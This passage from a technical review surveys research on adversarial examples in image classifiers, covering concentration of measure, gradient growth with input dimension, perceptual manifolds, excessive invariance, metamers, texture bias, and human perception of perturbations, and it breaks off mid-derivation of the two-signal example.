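The explanation is a property of spheres called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 for $n = 500$. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, for any choice of axis. If a classifier's errors cover 1% of the surface, they are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. Even that cap begins only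 about $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$ above the equator, so nearly every point on the sphere is close to an error.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this limit holds for every classifier. If $p$ is the accuracy on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (2.33 for 99%). Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were always close to the limit. Those networks' errors were about as far from the data as their frequency allowed.

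The theorem does not explain why a few errors remain after so much training, so Gilmer and colleagues studied a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly only if each coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million points, yet most coefficients were outside that range (325 by one count in the paper, 394 by another). A typical point is spread across all the coordinates, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the coordinates whose coefficients are out of range. When training started from a perfect solution, the average loss kept falling while the coefficients drifted out of range, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. With unlimited data, the same network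 found a perfect solution.

The spheres therefore do not make vulnerability inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect classifier for them that withstands attack after training on a modest number of points. Two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the classifier links all points closer than a threshold just above $\sqrt{2}$. This joins the inner points into one dense cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails, because outer points are generally closer to inner points than to each other.

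### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) generalises the argument. If a class takes up enough of the space, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary. The upper bound on the share of safe points rises with the highest density the class reaches anywhere, so the result is weak for a class packed into a small region.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, dispute that photographs are packed in this way. They argue that image collections leave most of the space empty and become more concentrated as resolution rises, because neighbouring pixels grow more alike. Higher resolution ought to make classification easier, so they look for the cause in the classifiers. Estimates of the dimension of photographs support the objection. Salvatore and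 colleagues put it at roughly 10 to 20 for a CIFAR-10 class. On a sphere with $n = 20$, a cap covering 1% of the surface would begin about half a radius from the equator, and most points would be far from any error.

The leaderboard figures for CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. On the spheres, networks could become more robust only by making fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, the standard network and the best robust one make almost the same number of errors on unmodified pictures, but only the robust one keeps most of its accuracy under attack. A standard network's errors therefore lie far closer to photographs than their number requires. Both networks take 3,072 numbers as input, and a 2019 experiment described in a later section raised robustness by changing only the training pictures. Concentration may set an outer limit on robustness, but it does not explain the sensitivity of standard networks.

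### Gradients that grow with the number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a role for dimension in how networks start training. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, which holds if the weights keep their size. Designers, however, start networks with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that the signal neither grows nor fades from layer to layer. An attacker who changes every input by $\epsilon$ then moves the output by about

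$$\epsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

They proved that the same growth holds for untrained ReLU networks with many layers, almost regardless of architecture. The theorems do not cover residual networks, which include WideResNets.

To test how training affects this pattern, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the summed size of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

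This seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, which were no easier to attack than the originals. The results probably differ because the classifiers use redundant pixels differently. If a picture contains four copies of each pixel, a classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight, which makes the enlarged picture no easier to attack. A regularised linear classifier tends towards this solution because regularisation keeps the weights small. A network starts with independent random weights for the copies. The total size of these weights grows with the square root of the number of copies, and ordinary training apparently leaves much of this growth in place. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test pictures than on training pictures, and suggest that networks fall back towards their initial behaviour away from the training data.

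Across all their training methods, the size of the gradient almost completely determined the vulnerability. This held for very small perturbations, at most 0.5% of the pixel range, where the linear approximation should work best. They also noticed that training beyond the point where the training loss stops improving can still raise test accuracy while greatly reducing robustness. Faint patterns that predict the label would explain why steeper gradients come with better accuracy, which leftover randomness does not obviously explain.

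### On and off the data manifold

A network is trained only on photographs. If these lie near a surface of about 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, roughly 3,050 independent directions lead away from it, and the training labels don't determine the correct answer along them. Several researchers have therefore proposed that adversarial examples lie off this surface, called the data manifold, where the network had no training data. Boundary tilting is one version of this account. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) develops another, based on the difference in dimension between the data and the surrounding space.

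An attack can succeed without leaving the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues' attack stays on the sphere, and Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), which also found adversarial examples on the data manifold. The sphere experiment is weaker evidence about photographs than it first appears, because its manifold has 499 dimensions and *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* describes it as under-sampled. Gaps between training points are much larger there than on a 20-dimensional surface.

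The two findings are compatible. An error on the manifold is an ordinary mistake on a possible photograph. An attacker finds it by searching, and better generalisation would remove it. A network with no such errors could still fail off the manifold. An attacker who can change any pixel has far more directions leading off the manifold than along it, which is consistent with most perturbations against standard networks looking like noise.

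### What networks accept as a class

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how a network behaves away from photographs. For each class $c$ they consider every possible picture to which the network gives more than 90% probability of belonging to $c$:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. They sample it with the search described earlier, which starts from random noise, follows the gradient of the log-probability of $c$, and stops at the first picture where the probability of $c$ is above 90%. They repeat the search up to a million times.

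They estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the pictures vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it equals

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The other measure, two nearest neighbours, compares each picture's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours in the collection. These distances are almost equal in many dimensions, since the median ratio of the second to the first is $2^{1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only a lower bound for the networks.

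| Collection of pictures | Values per picture | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard WideResNet-28-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by CLIP as "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs, one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | not given |
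| Accepted by a standard ResNet-50 (80% threshold) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not given |
| Accepted by CLIP for descriptions of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the difference an exponential misalignment between networks and people, and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples. If the images a network accepts as "cat" fill almost the whole space, every picture of a dog must lie close to one of them.

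For CLIP, which has no class probabilities, the threshold was a similarity of 0.6. The string of random letters served as a control, and the region of pictures that CLIP accepted for it had the same dimension as the regions for real descriptions. The size of a region therefore does not come from the complexity or variety of the concept, and it does not show whether CLIP has learned the concept at all.

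### The ellipsoid formula

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the accepted region with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random values. The second covers the remaining directions and vanishes if the ellipsoid is wide enough. For CIFAR-10 sizes, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of a few dimensions, almost as much as the 512 between two random pictures. In their simulation it falls to about 50 at full dimension. The formula itself gives about 11 with the same radii, probably because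 it treats a stretched ellipsoid as a sphere.

The downward trend is clear, but the formula's distances do not match real attacks. Changing every value by 8/255, the full attack budget, gives a squared length of only 3.0, so an ellipsoid at 50 would be out of reach. One network in the study has accepted regions with participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Even at 3,016, the formula's first term alone is 9.3, so taken literally, the formula would put all the network's regions beyond the budget. Yet under attack the network classifies only 43% of the test pictures correctly. This mismatch may be partly because an attack only has to make a wrong class win, not bring it to 90%. The formula is best read as an illustration of why larger regions tend to be closer.

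### The trend across 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that in more robust networks, the region of images assigned to each class should have fewer dimensions and lie farther from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The average dimension, measured by participation ratio, fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs of other classes were slightly shorter but also rose with robustness. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same two trends.

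The samples also looked different. Those from the network with 43% robust accuracy were still unrecognisable, but some from a network with 71% looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. These came from its lowest-dimensional regions, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even so, the main directions of variation in the accepted pictures matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

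### How far the comparison holds

The starting points probably account for much of the figure of 3,060. A million pictures of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below the maximum of 3,072 because the sample is finite. At ImageNet size the same calculation gives about 131,000, close to the value for the standard ResNet-50. The samples from standard networks are therefore almost as varied as the noise they started from. This shows that an accepted picture lies near almost any noise picture, but another way of sampling the region might not give 3,060.

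Strictly speaking, every region has full dimension, because the network's probability varies continuously and a picture above 90% stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The same is true of robust networks, and of people, who still see a cat after an imperceptible change to any pixel. The participation ratio measures how widely a particular sample spreads out, and the two samples were produced very differently, one by people who chose what to photograph and the other by an algorithm altering noise until it passed a threshold.

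A fair comparison would use every picture that people accept as a cat, including drawings, damaged prints and cats against absurd backgrounds. That set is far larger than any collection of photographs. If one clear photograph of a cat filled a quarter of a 224 × 224 frame and random static filled the rest, people would call the picture a cat whatever the static looked like. With enough samples, the participation ratio of these pictures alone would be about 113,000, not far below the figure for CLIP. The gap between 20 and 135,000 therefore greatly overstates the difference between human and machine perception. It is still true that standard networks and CLIP accept pictures of pure static, which people do not.

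### Correlation and cause

Nobody trained the 18 networks to have low-dimensional regions, which Salvatore and colleagues count in favour of their hypothesis. But robustness could also be what lowers the dimension. Small changes have little effect in a robust network, so the algorithm must move a noise picture a long way before the network assigns it to the target class. Moving a million pictures a long way towards the same class gives them large changes in common, which lowers the participation ratio. Distance and dimension would then both result from the weaker response to small changes, so they would not be independent evidence for the hypothesis.

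An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a network to reject noise-like pictures without showing it any adversarial perturbations of photographs. If its accepted regions shrank but its robust accuracy stayed at zero, dimension could not be the main cause. In an older test, Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network was never confident about random noise, yet their attack fooled it on more than half the test digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was so low that the altered digits typically lay far outside any region of 90% confidence. This result is only suggestive, because the perturbations were large enough to see and random noise is a weaker check than optimised noise.

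Salvatore and colleagues also cite the trend as evidence against the explanation from non-robust features, arguing that a network which merely ignored certain features would not compress its entire accepted region. This does not follow. A network that no longer responds to faint patterns can become confident only through large changes that fit the class, which would also compress the sampled region.

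## From 2018: classifiers compared with human vision

The static that standard networks and CLIP classify as a "cat" contains nothing a person would use to recognise a cat. From 2018, researchers compared classifiers with people more directly. Some changed the visible content of a picture and checked whether the network's output changed. Others showed people images with adversarial perturbations and measured whether the people's answers changed.

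### Different content, identical scores

Jacobsen called a classifier's failure to respond to changes in a picture's content "excessive invariance". In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues produced sets of pictures that show different objects but receive exactly the same scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

They used an invertible network, which turns the $d$ numbers of a picture into $d$ other numbers and can run backwards to recover the picture. Some of the output numbers serve as the class scores, $z_s$. The classifier ignores all the others, $z_n$. To make a hybrid, the team took the scores from picture A and the ignored numbers from picture B, and ran the network backwards:

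$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(A),\; z_n(B)\big)$$

The hybrid had A's scores by construction but looked like B. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network.

Many pictures share the same scores, as expected when a network reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 and leaves 149,528 free to vary. People also give one name to many different pictures. However, the network's free numbers surprisingly carry nearly all the visible content, including the content that decides the class.

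Suppose A is a cat and B a dog. The hybrid has different content from the cat photograph but the same scores, so the network looks too insensitive. It has much the same content as the dog photograph but very different scores, so the network also looks too sensitive. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two failures can involve the same picture and differ only in which photograph it is compared with. They also attacked ResNet-152, which is not invertible, by altering one picture until its scores matched those of another. This is an adversarial attack with a stricter goal, since it has to reproduce a whole list of scores and not just a label. The two failures are therefore distinct only when there is a limit on how much the picture may change.

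### Why training permits it

If one clue in the training pictures predicts the label perfectly, a network can bring the usual training loss, cross-entropy, close to zero by using that clue alone. Learning a second clue would then barely lower the loss.

Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $b$ reduces the uncertainty about $a$. For a picture $x$ with label $y$,

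$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

The left side is all the information about the label that the picture contains. Training increases the first term on the right. The last term measures only what the ignored numbers add once the scores are known, so it can be zero even if those numbers contain a complete second copy of the label information. An ordinary test set does not reveal the problem because the two copies agree on it, but an attacker can change one copy without changing the other.

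The ignored numbers did contain such a copy, because a second classifier that the team trained on them outperformed the original. The team then added a term to the loss that penalises the network whenever the second classifier succeeds, which moves label information into the scores. After this training, changing the ignored numbers altered the style of a handwritten digit but not which digit it was.

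Another experiment tested how much classifiers rely on a redundant clue instead of visible content. The team added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the digit's class. A ResNet learned the training set without error, but got 73.8% of the digits wrong when the extra pixel was missing. The invertible network's error rate was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the added loss term. In a second version, the background texture indicated the class during training and was random in the test. The three error rates rose to 87.8%, 73.7% and 60.0%, respectively.

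The network trained on images with the planted pixel is insensitive to the digit's shape because it relies on that one pixel. Photographs rarely contain such a reliable clue, so the error rates do not apply to them. But according to the non-robust features account, photographs contain many weaker clues with a similar effect.

### When robust training ignores real changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to give an image the same label despite changes to its pixels, but the network may then also miss changes to the image's content. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST because networks could already withstand large perturbations on that dataset.

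The researchers tried to alter each digit, within the budget, so that people would see a different digit. For each test digit, an algorithm searched the other classes for the closest match, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original to look more like that match. One researcher also edited digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

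| Permitted change | Made by | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, about 26 of 784 on average in successful cases | algorithm | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel | algorithm | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | algorithm | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |

The team then tested networks on the altered pictures that people now put in a different class. On those within the 0.3 budget, an undefended network gave people's new answer in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it in none. This follows from the training objective, which penalizes any answer other than "3" for every picture within 0.3 of a 3, even one that people read as a 5.

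A mathematical proof of robustness does not ensure that a network agrees with people. One network was proven to keep at least 87% of its test answers correct under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 of the algorithm's pictures, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that no change of up to 0.4 alters the correct label.

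Too large a budget is only part of the explanation. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 missed more real changes than the undefended network did. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, already reported that robust training increases this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues trace it to features that are *too* robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

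The MNIST budgets are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard need not ignore content as much. The 727 doubtful pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that the problem begins at 8/255 for some pictures.

### Metamers

These altered digits are all close to a real one. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for much more distant images that networks treat as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they computed metamers, which are pictures that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. The term comes from the study of colour vision, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

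The team started from random noise and followed the gradient until the activity in that layer matched the activity for the photograph. This condition is much stricter than that of Salvatore and colleagues, who required a single class probability to exceed 90%. In a network that passes information only forwards, images that match in one layer also match in every later layer, including the final scores.

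People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers for early layers closely resembled the original photograph. People's accuracy fell from layer to layer and came close to chance at the last ones, although the networks classified the metamers as well as they did real photographs. This held for five standard networks, tested with 22 people, and for five trained on larger datasets, tested with 21. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

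Other networks could not recognise most of the late-layer metamers either. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often fool networks other than the one they were made for, and a perturbation that fools several networks must exploit something they share. Much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable seems peculiar to one network, so metamers are weaker evidence about what classifiers in general learn from photographs.

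Adversarial training made the metamers clearly easier for people to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than photographs for every network tested. Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one far better than those of the other.

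Feather and colleagues explain this by comparing sets of pictures. A network is robust if it gives the same label to every picture that people cannot tell from the original. It passes the metamer test if people give the same label to every picture that the network represents in the same way as the original. A network can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The same distinction helps reconcile these results with those on MNIST, where robust training made networks miss more real changes. Tramèr and colleagues examined networks' final answers on images close to a real digit, while Feather and colleagues examined internal activity and started from noise. A robust network can be insensitive to the few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5 and still respond to enough of a photograph's structure that pure static no longer produces the same activity as the photograph.

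People may have peculiar metamers of their own, but nobody can compute them in the same way because the method needs access to the system's internal activity. *MAME*, a more recent project, instead uses people's feedback to guide a search for metamers.

### Shape against texture

Metamers show that a network is insensitive to much of what people see, but they don't show which visible properties it uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture by making images in which the two conflict. For instance, they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, using an algorithm that transfers the style of one picture to another.

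The team made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories. Each appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt processing in the brain. Participants then clicked on one of 16 icons. The team gave them instructions that favoured neither cue and told them that there was no right answer. The percentages below include only the answers that matched one of the two cues. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

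| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training pictures seem to be a large part of the cause. A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to contain most whole shapes, still had the right ImageNet class in its top five guesses 70% of the time. The team then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On these pictures, the patch network's top-five accuracy was 10%. An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers, up from 22%.

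That network was also more robust to most of the distortions tested, such as random noise and changes in contrast. None of these is an adversarial perturbation, so the improvement is weak evidence about sensitivity to computed noise. Feather and colleagues found that training on the repainted pictures made a network's metamers no easier to recognise. A preference for texture therefore cannot explain the whole difference from human vision.

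### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion about texture bias. It argues that the conflict pictures favoured texture for the networks and shape for the people. The transferred textures kept some colour and pieces of outline. They also covered the background, so the network received texture evidence from the whole picture but shape evidence only from the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

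They also object that a conflict test measures which cue a classifier prefers, which can differ from how much its accuracy depends on that cue. For example, a classifier might add 3 points for the class the texture suggests and 2 for the class the shape suggests. When the two conflict, it always chooses the texture's class, so it looks completely texture-biased. But if the texture is removed, the shape alone still gives the right answer, so a removal test, which measures dependence, would show no loss of accuracy.

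Burgert and colleagues ran the removal test on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. Each of the twenty participants saw a given photograph in only one version. It appeared for 200 milliseconds, and they chose a name for it from a written list. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its overall shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges weakened texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

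| Observer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

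With basic training, ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues removed fine texture from the images, and nearly three quarters when they cut each image into 36 pieces and shuffled them. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. The shuffled pieces are about 37 pixels wide and keep their texture, so a network that relied only on texture should have done much better.

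However, the comparison between the two cues is uneven. By the team's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left 18% of the shape, so part of the larger loss may be due to the stronger treatment. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

Comparisons between observers are safer, because all of them were tested on the same pictures. People lost far less accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 under every treatment except greyscale, where the gap was smaller. Modern training closed much of the gap without changing the architecture, although some of these training methods cut out parts of pictures and may have prepared the networks for the test. CLIP came closest to people, but it still classifies noise as a bedroom, so responding to damaged photographs as people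 do does not guarantee human-like responses to other images.

ResNet-50 depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. A single statement about what convolutional networks use is therefore unlikely to hold across datasets. The removal test weakens the claim that these networks are inherently biased towards texture, but it does not overturn the finding that they often follow texture when it conflicts with shape.

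### Adversarial pictures in a brief glimpse

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations that fool networks also affect people, under conditions that make people less accurate. If people did not respond at all, the perturbations would contain nothing that human vision uses.

The researchers computed each perturbation against ten networks at once to increase the chance that it would transfer. A layer in front of the networks blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, four times the customary CIFAR-10 limit. People could see a perturbation of this size, but with unlimited time they would still name the original object.

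Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In the control condition, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserved its size and general appearance but meant it no longer matched the picture. Another condition offered only wrong answers. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". This tested whether the perturbation could push people towards a particular class as well as make the picture harder to recognise. The researchers report that the perturbations influenced people's choices.

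*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a closely matching experiment, also with 38 people and a budget of 32, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with adversarial perturbations than with upside-down ones. Some of this increase may come from perturbations that cover important parts of the object. In a version without a time limit, about 50 other participants were wrong 13.5% of the time when telling cats from dogs, compared with 8.9% in the control condition.

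### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with no time limit and smaller perturbations, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not base their choice on the object.

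| Two versions of one photograph | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, or less cat-like, for networks | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", or with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

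The classes in the table are examples, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last experiment gives the strongest evidence that the perturbations carry information about a particular class. People gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. A general preference for the cleaner picture could not produce that difference.

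The effect grew with the budget but was detectable even at 2 levels. At that budget, participants in the last experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, and a network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If all other choices were guesses, the perturbation would have determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. Both were responding to perturbations computed for other systems, so the gap is not merely due to the attackers having access to the network's weights.

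An earlier dispute shows why so many controls are needed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels networks give to adversarial pictures, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and pictures, and depended on which answers people could choose from. People could often make an educated guess from a superficial feature such as colour. Controlling for these factors brought agreement close to chance. Many of the pictures in that dispute were obviously strange, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues added small perturbations to photographs.

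The effect also depends on which network generates the perturbation. With a budget of 16, another 396 people compared pictures perturbed using a transformer with pictures perturbed using a convolutional network of similar accuracy. They more often chose the transformer's picture as closer to the target class. The transformer's perturbations also followed the edges in the photograph more closely. People's choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength, so part of the influence may come from faint changes to contours, which people use to recognise objects.

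### Perturbations from robust classifiers

Perturbations computed against robust networks appear to affect people much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust networks to search for image changes small enough that researchers had assumed human perception would stay stable. Some of the resulting pictures made it much harder for people to recognize the object, and others led people to see a class chosen in advance. The "wormholes" of the title are these short routes from one perceived category to another.

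The human check by Bartoldson and colleagues points to the same conclusion. Most judges shared the network's wrong answer on some of the doubtful pictures, and these make up roughly 11% of all the attacked pictures that it had misclassified. The figure covers only the network's failures, not all perturbed pictures, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a few altered pixels can matter. The result still differs greatly from a two-point shift in a forced choice.

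A plausible explanation for the difference is that an attacker can fool a standard network with almost any image change it is sensitive to, and most of these changes mean little to people. A robust network no longer responds strongly to such changes, so the attacker has to use ones that still affect its scores, and these more often resemble part of another object. If so, the perturbations that fool networks should look less like noise as the networks improve.

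*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) looks at differences between people, starting from the hypothesis that pictures near a network's decision boundary will also divide human observers. It reports that a limited amount of data on people's choices was enough to align networks with this variation. Such pictures are ambiguous by design, so they do not test whether people notice a small change to a clear photograph. But they undermine the assumption that there is always a single human answer to judge the network against.

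### How well "imperceptible" and "salient" describe human vision

"Imperceptible" can mean that people cannot see a change, that it does not alter what they call the object, or that it has no effect on their choices. Whether people can see a change depends on the budget, the picture and the viewing conditions. Small perturbations from standard networks rarely alter what people call the object. Even at 16 levels, participants made relatively few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name it. Perturbations from robust networks can alter what people call the object. Even at 2 levels, perturbations affect people's choices, at least when they compare two pictures and the object does not help them choose.

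Shape can fairly be called salient when it conflicts with texture, since people followed shape in about 96% of their usable answers. But people do not need an intact outline to recognize an object. They kept three quarters of their accuracy when the 36 pieces of an image were shuffled, so they can also use parts and local detail. The salient content of a photograph includes several overlapping cues, and people can usually name the object without one of them.

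The size of a change also does not determine whether it affects an image's semantic content. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the goldfinch plainly recognisable. A network therefore cannot use length alone to detect the pineapple while ignoring the noise. A better measure of distance would have to place each picture closer to all pictures of the same class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

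## 2018 to 2019: predictive features that tiny changes can reverse

In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that training for accuracy gives classifiers the steep slope that near-linearity does not explain. In their account, photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the label. A classifier learns to use these patterns because they improve its accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them with changes too small for people to see.

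### The two-signal example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described an artificial task in which this must happen. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong input and many faint ones. With 10,000 faint inputs and numbers that meet their conditions, the task is:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{10001} \sim \mathcal{N}(0.03\,y,\;1)$$

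The strong input $x_1$ represents a visible cue, such as an object's shape, and is wrong in one case out of twenty. Each faint input comes from a normal distribution with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Together, the faint inputs predict the label better than the strong one does. Their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only about once in 740 cases.

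The most accurate classifier adds up the log-odds from all the inputs, meaning the logarithm of how much likelier each value is under +1 than under −1. For the strong input this is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ when the input is +1, and −2.94 when it is −1. For a faint input with value $x$, it is the logarithm of a ratio between two normal densities:

$$\ln\frac{e^{-(x-0.03)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+0.03)^2/2}} = 0.06\,x$$

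The best score is therefore

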